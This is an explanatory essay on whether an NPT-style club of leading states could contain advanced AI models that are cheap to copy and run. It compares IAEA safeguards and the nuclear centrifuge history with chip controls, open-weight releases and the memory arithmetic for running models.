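# Can an NPT-style non-proliferation regime contain advanced AI that is easy to run and copy?

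## What is an NPT-style regime, and what would one for AI consist of?

Under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), five states keep nuclear weapons, and nearly all others promise never to acquire them and get help with civilian nuclear energy in return. Some scholars think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could come under a regime of the same design, in which a few leading states would hold the most capable systems, deny them to everyone else and share the benefits. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) calls this design NPT+. Others doubt that it can work for AI, because a finished AI model is a file, and anyone who has a copy can run it on far less hardware than its makers needed to create it. They think a few states cannot keep such a file to themselves unless somebody also monitors or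 controls the computers.

### The nuclear bargain

The official text, in the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states meet this definition: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and it has never joined.

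Under Article I the five promise not to hand nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help any state without the bomb to get one, but the wording does not bar them from helping each other. Under Article II the remaining members promise not to accept nuclear weapons, build them, or seek help in building them. Article III requires members without the bomb to accept "safeguards", meaning accounting and inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all the nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. It also bars every member from supplying a state without the bomb with nuclear material, or with equipment specially designed to produce it, unless the material comes under safeguards.

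The treaty also offers its members benefits in return. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" of all members to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and members that have the technology agree to share equipment, materials and knowledge. Article V obliged members to make the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions (for digging canals, say) available cheaply to states without the bomb, with no charge for research and development. The service was never used, but it is an early version of an idea that comes up again with AI, in which the owner sells the use of a technology without handing over the technology itself.

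Article VI requires all members, including the five nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. The five make no other promise about the size of their own arsenals, and the treaty sets no deadline for this one and provides no inspections to verify it. Article X allows any member to leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk.

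### Whom the inspectors inspect

The IAEA was founded in 1957, before the treaty. Its work depends on the fact that a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which states need conspicuous plants to make and which inspectors can weigh. Each state reports how much material it holds, and inspectors check those records against the material itself. The IAEA describes how they also install tamper-proof seals and cameras at the facilities. According to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, the aim is to detect any diversion of "significant quantities" of material in good time, and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection.

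Checking declared material does not reveal what a state has left undeclared. In 1991 the IAEA uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq, an NPT member, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's history of safeguards. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol, under which states declare more and inspectors may visit more places. By the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force by June 2025, and 144 of them also had the protocol. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported that inspectors carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites in 2024.

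The burden of safeguards falls very unevenly. In May 2023, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards agreements*, 182 states had comprehensive agreements, which cover all nuclear material on their territory or under their control. The five nuclear-weapon states instead have "voluntary offer" agreements, under which each state lists the facilities it is willing to open and the agency chooses among them. As the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, notes, the NPT does not oblige these five to accept any safeguards, and their offers cover only civilian material and sites. India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, have agreements that cover only listed items. The Additional Protocol is uneven too. The IAEA explains that a state with a comprehensive agreement that signs the protocol must accept all of it, while a nuclear-weapon state may choose which measures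 to accept.

The legal reason is that safeguards check the promise in Article II, which the five never made, so an inspector who came across a British warhead would have found nothing forbidden. The voluntary offers have other purposes and don't limit what the five may build. The United States made its offer to show that inspection would not put other countries' industries at a disadvantage. When governments negotiated the Additional Protocol, many states without the bomb urged Washington to accept that too, according to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, an article-by-article analysis of the American version. The offers also have some practical use. The IAEA monitors large amounts of British plutonium, and it notes that sealing a shipment where it sets out is more efficient.

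*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and mentions an oversight body like the IAEA among the prominent borrowings. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed one with colleagues in 2023. If such a body inspected the leading AI developers, it would be doing what the IAEA has never done to the leading nuclear powers. Emery-Xu and colleagues call the NPT "a great power solution" and treat inspection of the great powers as a different kind of regime.

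The treaty itself is under strain. Its members meet every few years to review it, and in May 2026 they failed for the third time running to agree on a final document. In Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), Libby Flatoff and Daryl Kimball report that a major cause was American diplomats' insistence on a sentence declaring that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear facilities. Many other states wanted the document to mention the IAEA board's finding that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. By November, members of the Iranian parliament were debating whether to leave the treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). This makes a bargain in which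 the weaker side accepts inspection and expects security in return look less attractive. Even so, only nine states have nuclear weapons 58 years after the signing, and delegates at the failed conference still expressed general support for the treaty.

Exporting states also coordinate through looser groups that aren't based on a treaty. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. Its weaker successor is the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states police sales to outsiders and exchange information about transfers of weapons and their precursors. The Nuclear Suppliers Group does similar work for nuclear material and equipment, and the Australia Group for the ingredients of chemical and biological weapons. Members agree on lists of controlled goods, and each government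 then licenses its own exporters. The main difference from the NPT is that countries denied the goods have no say and no claim to compensation.

### What there is to deny

An AI club would need something to withhold, and AI has no exact counterpart to plutonium. Critics whom Hatz cites point to this and other differences: AI is a general-purpose technology, it is digital and hard to detect, private firms lead the research, and experts disagree about the risks. Hatz answers that the comparison is still useful, because it is worth knowing that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a fair reason to study the comparison, but a government that wants to copy the treaty still has to know which parts carry over, and for that it needs a rough idea of how developers make and run an AI model.

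A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer processes an enormous quantity of text, images or other data and gradually adjusts the weights until the model's predictions are good. Running the trained model to answer questions or carry out tasks is called inference. Both take computing power, or compute, but training takes far more than a single use of the model. In 2024, Emery-Xu and colleagues wrote that the compute behind many frontier systems (the most capable of their time) cost on the order of $100 million, while a single use might cost a few cents. Many more actors can therefore run a model than can build one. Emery-Xu and colleagues see this as a reason to govern AI early, at the stage where few actors are involved, while critics of an AI club draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact.

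Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send requests over the internet and get answers without receiving the weights. Other developers publish the weights. Anyone can then download the open-weight model, run it on suitable hardware and modify it, and the developer cannot recall it.

Developers train and run large models on specialised chips that do many calculations in parallel and exchange data at very high speed. Few firms can make these chips. American companies, Nvidia above all, design most of them, using largely American software. Factories in Taiwan produce a very large share of the most advanced ones. Those factories depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and are built only by the Dutch company ASML. Each of these steps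 is a chokepoint, meaning that a government can control it because it has few suppliers and is hard to replace.

Emery-Xu and colleagues divide the ingredients of AI into algorithms and data, which are easy to copy, share and steal, and compute, which they see as a more promising target for regulation. They think the physical infrastructure for compute may even be easier to regulate than that of nuclear weapons.

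### The design of NPT+

NPT+ has three components. The core is a non-proliferation regime, which limits development of the technology to a few actors. The second component consists of agreements or norms on how those actors may use what they have. The third is economic compensation for those who go without the technology. The "plus" refers to the norms of use, which the NPT's own text hardly contains. For example, Washington and Moscow agreed their limits on deployed warheads in separate treaties.

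Emery-Xu and colleagues don't list the regime's members, but they refer to a few great powers, give the United States and China as examples, and observe that virtually all the major AI firms are American, Chinese or British. The firms would join with their states. Most of the world would be outside, along with every criminal or terrorist group. China's place is awkward because it would realistically have to be a founding member, yet the article's example of non-proliferation in AI is American export controls on advanced chips and chip-making machines, which are aimed at China. One prospective member is therefore trying to hold back another. NPT+ would require the two countries to end that effort, or at least agree on a limit to it, and jointly hold back everyone else.

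The club would deny outsiders chips, model weights and possibly know-how. Chips come first because governments can count them. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest tracking them from the factory to the data centre, for instance with a running ledger of all relevant chips or with location trackers, to prevent large concentrations of computing power outside the major powers. Weights would have to stay on guarded servers. Emery-Xu and colleagues favour giving users access to advanced AI through an API, and warn that the rules for this must be in place before the technology spreads. They also mention that a club might restrict the sharing of the newest algorithms or the migration of leading researchers. This looks like the weakest option, since they describe the ability to produce the necessary algorithms as fairly widely dispersed.

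They say little about norms inside the club. Their nuclear model is the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties (START), in which the two largest nuclear powers capped their deployed warheads. By then each could survive a first strike and hit back, so another warhead added little. For AI, they suggest that members might disclose their military doctrines to rivals, which a state can do without giving away the capability itself. They do not work out what members would promise about their models.

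Compensation would come largely through APIs and other forms of "structured access", in which outsiders use the technology under conditions that its holder sets. This is a weaker offer than Article IV of the NPT, under which a country can own its reactor and train its own engineers. A country that uses a foreign model through an API has only a service, which the provider can cut off within hours. The closer precedent is Article V, under which nuclear-weapon states would carry out peaceful nuclear explosions for other countries on request.

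Related proposals share much of this structure. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), which Hatz summarises, is named after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". Its members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits widely, and together withholding essential inputs from states that stay out. The first commitment would subject members' own developers to safety rules, which is more than the NPT requires of its nuclear-weapon states.

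### Why the club looks feasible

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare NPT+ with two more ambitious designs. Verifiable limits would cap AI development in the leading states as well, and check that they comply. Under an international monopoly, one international body would hold the inputs needed for the most advanced AI. They prefer NPT+ mainly because they judge that strong states are more likely to accept it.

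A club leaves the strong where they are. Great powers tend to fear arrangements that limit them, because a rival might cheat or capture the institution in charge, whereas non-proliferation reinforces a lead that they already have. It also needs fewer signatures. The states that run the Missile Technology Control Regime, another supplier club, never needed the agreement of the countries they refuse to supply, and the United States imposed its chip controls alone. (The article calls these controls the Chips Act. That law mainly subsidises chip factories in America; the controls come from rules of the Commerce Department.)

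The checks are less intrusive too, because they monitor goods crossing borders rather than what a state does inside them. The authors expect this to hold for AI hardware and perhaps even for software. Having few members also means there are few suspects, so a violation is easier to attribute, and each member can learn a good deal about the others through ordinary espionage.

Finally, they argue that cheating does less damage under such a regime, because a tenth nuclear state upsets the balance of power much less than the first did. A latecomer therefore gains less by breaking the rules. Major powers like this kind of agreement because its sudden failure would not leave them at a decisive disadvantage.

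This argument seems right about rivalry between states, but it does not carry over to misuse. If a model could help a small group kill a great many people, the tenth holder would be about as worrying as the second, and possibly more so, since the first holders tend to be states with something to lose. Emery-Xu and colleagues call a technology "destruction-dominant" when it can cause large-scale destruction and there is no defence against it, and they think it is probably imperative to keep such a technology in few hands. So the club would be most needed where one late leak would do the most harm.

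The paper's conclusion calls NPT+ the most feasible of the multilateral regimes because it has a precedent, requires only mild monitoring, and many of the relevant actors are already "in the club". But the abstract says it is too soon to tell which regime is most feasible, so it is a little unclear how firm the conclusion's verdict is. The two statements are consistent if they mean that NPT+ would be the easiest regime to set up, but nobody yet knows whether it would be enough.

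### Three obstacles

Emery-Xu and colleagues find three obstacles that every non-proliferation regime faces, whatever the technology.

Such a regime can erode because the technologies it restricts have civilian uses. Exclusion costs money, and those who bear the cost will protest unless somebody compensates them. Powerful states and their firms would also like to sell to the excluded. This pressure grows when the danger seems to recede, as it did after the Cold War, when the strict CoCom gave way to the weaker Wassenaar Arrangement. Counterintuitively, then, a regime may need more upkeep as the risk of catastrophe shrinks. Commercial pressure would be stronger on an AI regime than it was on the nuclear one, because far more industries have a use for AI than for enriched uranium.

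A non-proliferation regime can also fail because it depends on the great powers for enforcement, and they are tempted to supply their friends or ignore their violations. They may also lose interest in supporting the regime, and a treaty cannot replace the security guarantees they provide. On one account, the NPT worked because the superpowers made it a pillar of their foreign policy, protecting states that complied and threatening states that did not. On the same account, countries such as Ukraine will feel more pressure to acquire nuclear weapons as that order decays. The dispute over Iran fits this description.

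The last obstacle is monitoring. Its difficulty depends on the technology of the day and on how much power states believe a given input would give them. Nuclear monitoring has been imperfect, and the better example is Iraq, which ran a secret programme while inside the treaty. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention South Africa as a state that developed nuclear weapons entirely undetected, but this overstates the case, since Soviet and American satellites spotted its test site in 1977. They write that nuclear technologies and their inputs are probably easier to monitor than AI, with the "possible but important exception" of the chips. By tracking chips, a club could see where the means of training a large model had gone, but not who already had a copy of the weights.

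## Why might easy spread defeat such a regime?

Emery-Xu and colleagues, who argue for the club, note that many people fear the spread of AI will be almost impossible to check, because housing a finished system takes far fewer resources than building one. If those people are right, an NPT-style regime can succeed only if it is combined with extensive monitoring and verification, or with extremely tight control of the physical infrastructure.

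### The argument step by step

The passage takes up two sentences and leaves some of the steps to the reader. Written out, it goes roughly like this:

1. Running a finished AI model takes far less infrastructure than creating it.
2. For this reason copies of advanced models, or other models as good, will reach people outside the club.
3. A club that relies only on denying the technology to outsiders therefore cannot contain advanced AI.
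4. An NPT-style regime succeeds only if the club does contain it.
5. Only extensive monitoring and verification, or very tight control of the physical infrastructure, could make up for the failure.
6. So an NPT-style regime fails unless it includes one of these.

Emery-Xu and colleagues don't assert all of this. They attribute the fear to other people, make the conclusion conditional ("If this is the case"), and in their next paragraph consider a world in which the club does hold. Citing them as saying that no club can contain AI would omit that condition. Elsewhere, they point out that only specialists handle the inputs of nuclear technology, whereas ordinary people have AI on ordinary devices. They call it unclear what kinds of denial could work for "such an everyday technology".

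Few people dispute premise 1, though it matters how much less hardware a finished model needs, because that determines which outsiders could use a stolen copy. The step to premise 2 is harder to defend. Things don't leak merely because they are small; banks rely on passwords, which take up almost no space. Advanced AI spreads only if someone steals a model, its developer publishes it, or an outsider builds one as good. Being easy to run makes theft and publication matter more, since whoever gets the file can use it, but it doesn't cause either. It also doesn't affect whether outsiders can build their own model, which depends on how quickly the cost of training falls.

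History gives some reason to expect leaks. Hatz summarises a 2022 study by Ord of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs and that Soviet spies penetrated. Ord expects that an AI project with the same security would also lose its key ideas, and that rival teams would stay close behind. But people carry ideas in their heads, and a club might well guard a very large file better than it could guard ideas.

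Premise 5 is doubtful for a different reason. Later in their article, Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that inspectors may not be able to detect cheating reliably once hardware and know-how are widely dispersed, "including on ordinary devices". Easy spread could therefore defeat the inspectors as well as the club. So even if every premise is true, it follows only that a club on its own will fail, and a club with inspectors may or may not do better.

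### Contain what, and from whom?

Whether a club has to stop every copy, as premise 4 requires, depends on what its members are trying to achieve. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes two aims that people often confuse. A government with a "frontier target" cares about the most capable models at any given time, perhaps because it wants to stay ahead of a rival. A government with a "fixed-capability target" cares about a particular level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the American power grid or make smallpox in a garage. Few developers can afford to compete at the frontier, because training the best model costs more every year. But any fixed level of ability becomes cheaper to reach over time and remains just as dangerous.

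Toner illustrates this with a thought experiment in which advances in nuclear technology keep reducing both the amount of uranium a small bomb needs and how enriched it must be. At first, governments could cope by watching large uranium stocks and advanced enrichment plants. Later they would have to watch ever smaller quantities, and eventually anyone with a large enough plot of land would come under suspicion, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The regime would become both more invasive and less effective. Toner says that this has fortunately not happened with nuclear technology but has happened with AI, where work that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a good gaming chip within a couple of years.

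Toner criticizes *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposes to keep dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into the models. She is open to all of these tools but objects to the goal of indefinitely keeping such models from spreading. She thinks chip export controls are useless against somebody running eight graphics processors in a basement, but much more realistic as a way to limit who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips.

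The strength of the argument therefore depends on which of the two aims the club has. A rival state that steals the world's best model has the best model only until the club trains a better one. Without a large cluster, the rival will struggle to train a successor, and it can run only as many copies as its chips allow. A club that mainly wants to stay ahead can survive an occasional theft, so premise 4 is too strong for that aim.

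If the aim is to keep a fixed capability from everybody outside the regime, a single leak can defeat it, and nobody can undo the leak. Some people answer that defenders will always have newer models than attackers and could use them to repair software or develop vaccines. Toner thinks this will work to some extent in some cases, but she sees it as a way to use the time before a capability spreads, not as a reason to try to stop the spread permanently. She also reports that many advocates of non-proliferation, when pressed, want something more modest, such as delaying the open release of new capabilities by a year or two. The six steps do little to undermine that position, because a regime meant only to delay the spread doesn't need to contain anything permanently.

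### "Big Compute" and "Proliferation"

Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, a Cambridge master's dissertation, presents this divide as a clash between two sets of assumptions. The "Big Compute" paradigm, which Kembery finds behind most existing AI policy, assumes that capable models need enormous computing power, which few firms can afford, so regulators have few firms to watch. On this view, the compute used in a training run gives early warning of what the model will be able to do, and governments can find the chips because they are physical objects. A firm that gave away its best model would be committing "financial suicide".

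Kembery calls what may come next the "Proliferation" paradigm. It consists of five developments, abbreviated as SHADOW: small models, hidden models, augmented models, decentralised processes and open-weight models. A small model can stay below the compute thresholds at which the European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties. A hidden model is unreported or unlicensed. Augmentation improves an existing model, and decentralised training spreads the work over scattered machines, leaving no single large data centre for regulators to find. The shift to open-weight models had clearly begun by the time Kembery finished writing. Klyman and Piliero (2024) pointed out in *AI and the A-bomb* that in September 2024 anyone could download many models just one generation behind the best.

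How quickly models will become more efficient is uncertain. Kembery cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute language models need for a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 13 months. Over five years, that would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 140, though the margin of error allows anything from about 25 to about 2,500. Kembery also cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the cost of training a model of any given ability falls about a thousandfold in five years. On that projection, somebody could train the equivalent of a leading 2024 model in 2029 for the price of a family car. Kembery adds that efficiency gains may hit unforeseen limits.

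The two paradigms can hold at once. As Toner describes, the newest models may go on needing vast clusters while the abilities of older ones move onto cheaper machines. Kembery also suggests that growth at the frontier could speed up this move, in a "slipstream effect", if the strongest models learn to do AI research and find more efficient algorithms. If so, the faster a club's members advanced, the sooner outsiders could do without the inputs the club controls.

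### How far the nuclear comparison carries

Horowitz and Kahn argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that comparing AI to nuclear weapons is misleading from the start. They give three reasons, some stronger than others.

One difficulty, which several critics raise, is that AI is general-purpose, whereas nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. Klyman and Piliero add that the nuclear regime has a fairly clear line to enforce. A country can generate nuclear power without using bomb-grade uranium or extracting plutonium from spent fuel, the steps that lead to a bomb. No such line separates harmless AI from harmful AI, since a system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Emery-Xu and colleagues see a similar danger in the hardware. If the chips on which whole economies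 depend are good enough for advanced AI, they argue, a regime that restricts chips will be "difficult or impossible to construct".

Horowitz and Kahn also argue that AI has no excludable input, meaning nothing essential that its owners can keep from others. They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get. For nuclear weapons, that is plutonium and enriched uranium. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI, but Horowitz and Kahn don't think they are excludable enough. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia's chips into China, Chinese firms may in time learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

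Their remaining point is that AI has graduated value, meaning that it is useful in proportion to how well it performs, whereas even an old and crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position. (They allow that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, might be an exception.) This objection concerns rivalry between states, where graduated value helps the club, because members can tolerate some leakage if a slightly worse model brings only slightly less power. Misuse is again different, because once a model is good enough to guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, a better one adds comparatively little to the danger.

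The usual reply to Horowitz and Kahn is that chips are at least partly equivalent to fissile material. *Superintelligence Strategy* makes the strongest version of this argument, proposing to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". It argues that compute largely determines what a model can do, much as the quantity of fissile material influences a bomb's yield, and cites a correlation of over 95% between a model's training compute and its scores on standard tests. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares training a model to enriching uranium because both depend on an input that is hard to produce and that governments could regulate. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that compute is well suited to regulation because governments can detect, withhold and measure it.

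Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, explains that compute is detectable because training an advanced AI system takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, which nobody can buy or use inconspicuously. This reasoning holds for training, but not for running a finished model on a few machines. More compute also tends to produce a better model, but that correlation doesn't guarantee that a given ability will need as much compute next year as it does now.

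Each nuclear bomb needs its own fissile material, but an AI model can be copied without repeating the computation used to train it. In Belfield's comparison, the enrichment plant produces a file. Hatz notes that even Sastry and colleagues, who made the best-known case for governing compute, concede that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. They add that chips are harder to detect than uranium because chips aren't radioactive. Klyman and Piliero similarly think that governments can limit who builds the most advanced models, but that stopping the spread of a model once it exists will be "next to impossible".

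### The nuclear regime after the centrifuge

The nuclear case itself casts doubt on Horowitz and Kahn's rule that a cartel needs something nobody else can get. To make uranium fit for a bomb, a state has to separate a rare isotope from a common one, and the preferred machine for this is the gas centrifuge. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any materials that exporters could withhold. Kemp, a nuclear engineer who had advised the US State Department on non-proliferation, studied the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

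Kemp allows that supply controls may once have mattered. In an MIT News interview, *3 Questions*, he says that technology was once a barrier, but that this barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp as saying that early enrichment used nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that made enough material for one bomb a year, fitted into a high-school cafeteria and ran on a single diesel generator. Kemp thought that such a plant might cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

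Many states have built centrifuges on their own. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports Kemp's finding that 14 countries acquired them with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, gives a slightly different count in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, where he says that 13 of the 20 states that have built enrichment facilities did so without outside help. So Toner is only partly right that nuclear technology has not developed as in her thought experiment. A bomb still needs about as much enriched uranium as before, but the plant that makes it is now much smaller, and Kemp warns that a small secret one is very hard to detect.

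By Horowitz and Kahn's rule, the nuclear regime should then have collapsed. Kemp argues that it survived because most states capable of building nuclear weapons chose not to. Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges independently and never built a bomb. He thinks most such states would rather keep their economic and security ties with countries like the United States, and that the norm against nuclear weapons also plays a part. His evidence for this is weaker than his evidence about centrifuges. The explanation comes from the interview, while the article leaves the causes of restraint to other researchers. Jenkins similarly argues that treaty members benefit from each other's restraint, and that a state trying to join the nuclear powers late can't be sure of "getting in unscathed".

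Jenkins also counts nine states that did secret nuclear work, or were suspected of it, after joining the treaty, and says that all but Iraq and Syria abandoned the work well short of a weapon. The count seems to leave out North Korea, which joined the treaty, announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a bomb in 2006.

Kemp would keep supply controls. They make a state develop the technology itself and spend time solving its own problems, and they make high-performance centrifuges harder to get. They also make things harder for governments that are bad at running a research programme. Kemp names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as states that failed for that reason.

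This weakens the argument from easy spread as it applies to relations between states. An AI club might last even after outsiders could obtain the technology, if most governments decided they were better off respecting the rules. The club would then rely mainly on compensation and security guarantees, and use export controls to slow the technology's spread. But states would give up more through restraint than they do in the nuclear case. Sweden gave up very little prosperity by not having a bomb, while a country that renounced advanced AI might give up a great deal. Restraint would also be harder to observe. Many of Kemp's states are content with the ability to build a weapon, and would still have to do a good deal of work to produce an arsenal. A state that has suitable hardware and the weights of a dangerous model can start using the model the same day.

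### Groups that have nothing to lose

Kemp credits trade, alliances and reputation with holding states back. These pressures apply much less to terrorists and criminals, since a terrorist group, for example, has no trade agreement to lose. The nuclear regime deals with such groups through governments. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 obliges every state to pass and enforce laws against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to non-state actors. This approach is reasonable for nuclear weapons because nearly all the dangerous material is in places that some government controls, and the material cannot be copied like software.

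Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, argue that AI means controls aimed at states are no longer sufficient. When people use a model over the internet, its provider can watch for signs that somebody is working on a weapon, refuse to answer and close the account. The provider can do none of this when people run the model on their own hardware. Pan and Cheng propose taxing developers according to how much their models could contribute to such weapons. A tax might make developers more careful about what they publish next, but it wouldn't affect the copies people already have.

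A downloaded model also removes part of the one obstacle that Kemp still takes seriously, the need to organise a research programme. Libya could buy parts but failed because it couldn't run the project. A group that downloads a finished model gets the result of somebody else's research programme and only has to install it. The group would still need a laboratory to make a pathogen, or access to the systems it wanted to attack. How much danger a leaked copy adds depends on how much of this remaining work the model can do, and on whether the group can get a machine that can run it.

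## How much hardware does it take to run an advanced model?

Running a model takes far less hardware than training one, but it could still take anything from a gaming computer to a building full of chips. A club would have to plan very differently for those two cases.

### The arithmetic

Three rules of thumb give a rough answer. They use the number of parameters (also called weights) and the number of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes).

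- Memory to hold a model ≈ parameters × bytes per parameter
- Operations to train it ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens
- Operations to run it ≈ 2 × active parameters, for each token

The word "active" is needed because many large models are "mixtures of experts", made up of many sub-networks, and each token passes through only a few of them. The machine has to hold all the parameters in memory, since the next token may need any of them, but it calculates only with the active ones. The 2 in the last formula stands for one multiplication and one addition per active parameter. Training takes three times as much computation per token because the computer also has to work backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each weight.

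Training a model with one trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion operations, or about 2.9 × 10^24. The H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, can do nearly 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run training job gets perhaps 40% of that. A cluster of 2,000 H100s would therefore need about 40 days. A single server with eight of them would need about 28 years, and it wouldn't have enough memory anyway, because training commonly takes around 16 bytes per parameter, or 16 terabytes (TB) for this model.

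Running the finished model is much easier. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, but users can round the weights to 4 bits, or half a byte, and usually lose little quality. The trillion weights then fill 500 gigabytes (GB). An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so an eight-chip server has 640 GB, enough for the weights with 140 GB left over for the text being processed. Such a server costs a few hundred thousand dollars, and cloud companies rent them by the hour. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, has the same numbers of total and active parameters as this example. According to the website Local AI Master, it runs on eight H100s or four of Nvidia's newer B200 chips.

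Training a model of any size takes as much computation as generating three times the number of tokens in its training data, because the number of active parameters appears in both the training and the running formula and cancels out. In the example, that is 45 trillion generated tokens. Somebody who generated a million tokens a day would need more than 120,000 years to reach that total, while a service with 100 million users who each generated 10,000 tokens a day would reach it in 45 days. The contrast that Emery-Xu and colleagues draw between the large amount of computation needed for training and the small amount needed for a single use is thus fair for a small group with a stolen copy, but much less so for a state that wants to use the model across its economy.

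Training a frontier model takes far more computation than in the example. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the largest training run it knew of by mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. That is more than 170 times as many as in the example, and would take 2,000 H100s nearly 20 years. Developers rarely publish such figures, so there may have been larger runs.

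### What fits on which machine

A single server of H100s can no longer hold the largest open-weight models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that the company's successor to K2.6 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. Bunea (2026), in *Kimi K3*, dates the release of its weights to 27 July 2026, three months after K2.6. Although most of the weights are already in a 4-bit format, the file takes up about 1.56 TB. Holding it would take three servers of H100s, or one server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips.

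| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights | Hardware that can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model for a top gaming card | about 40 billion | about 22 GB | one RTX 5090 (32 GB) |
| Kimi K2.6, at 4 bits | 1 trillion | about 500 GB | eight H100s (640 GB) |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | about 1,560 GB | eight B300s (about 2,300 GB) |

The hardware needed to run a model near the frontier has been growing. The leading American developers seldom publish the size of their best models, so a stolen closed model might need even more. This helps a non-proliferation club a little. But a medium-sized company, a university or a rich criminal gang could easily afford three servers, and a club that looked only for clusters of thousands of chips would miss them.

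People who can't get hold of a server can wait until a much smaller model does the same things. In 2025, Epoch AI measured how long this wait had been. It first calculated the largest model that would fit on the best gaming card of the day, allowing 0.54 bytes for each parameter, about 6.6 GB for the cache that holds the text in progress, and 2 GB for overhead. The limit was roughly 28 billion parameters for Nvidia's RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500. Epoch AI then collected test scores for the best open models under the limit and for the best models of any kind, fitted a trend line to each group, and averaged the distance between the two lines.

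On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, the models that run on a gaming card were 7.4 months behind the frontier. On MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge and reasoning, they were 7.3 months behind. The lag was 6.3 months on an index that combines several tests, but the index includes these two tests, so it is not independent evidence. The lag was longest, at 12.4 months, on LM Arena, where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one.

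The LM Arena figure is probably closest to what a user would notice. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to have tuned small open models for particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer than the lag in test scores. For example, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which Epoch AI lists at 1.8 trillion parameters, scored 31% on GPQA Diamond. Ten months later, Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium scored 33% with only 14 billion parameters. But LM Arena voters still clearly preferred GPT-4, and in Epoch AI's data no model that could run on a gaming card overtook it there until Google's Gemma 2 in June 2024.

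The study also assumed that the model handles only about 8,000 tokens at a time. Models that reason at length before they answer were already averaging 20,000 tokens of output in some cases, which would increase the cache to about 15 GB. By the same formula, an RTX 5090 would then have room for only about 25 billion parameters. An agent, a model that works through a long task on its own, may need even more memory. But Epoch AI counted only models that fit entirely in the card's own memory. Larger models can run partly from the computer's ordinary memory. This is much slower, but a group with one dangerous question could leave the machine running overnight.

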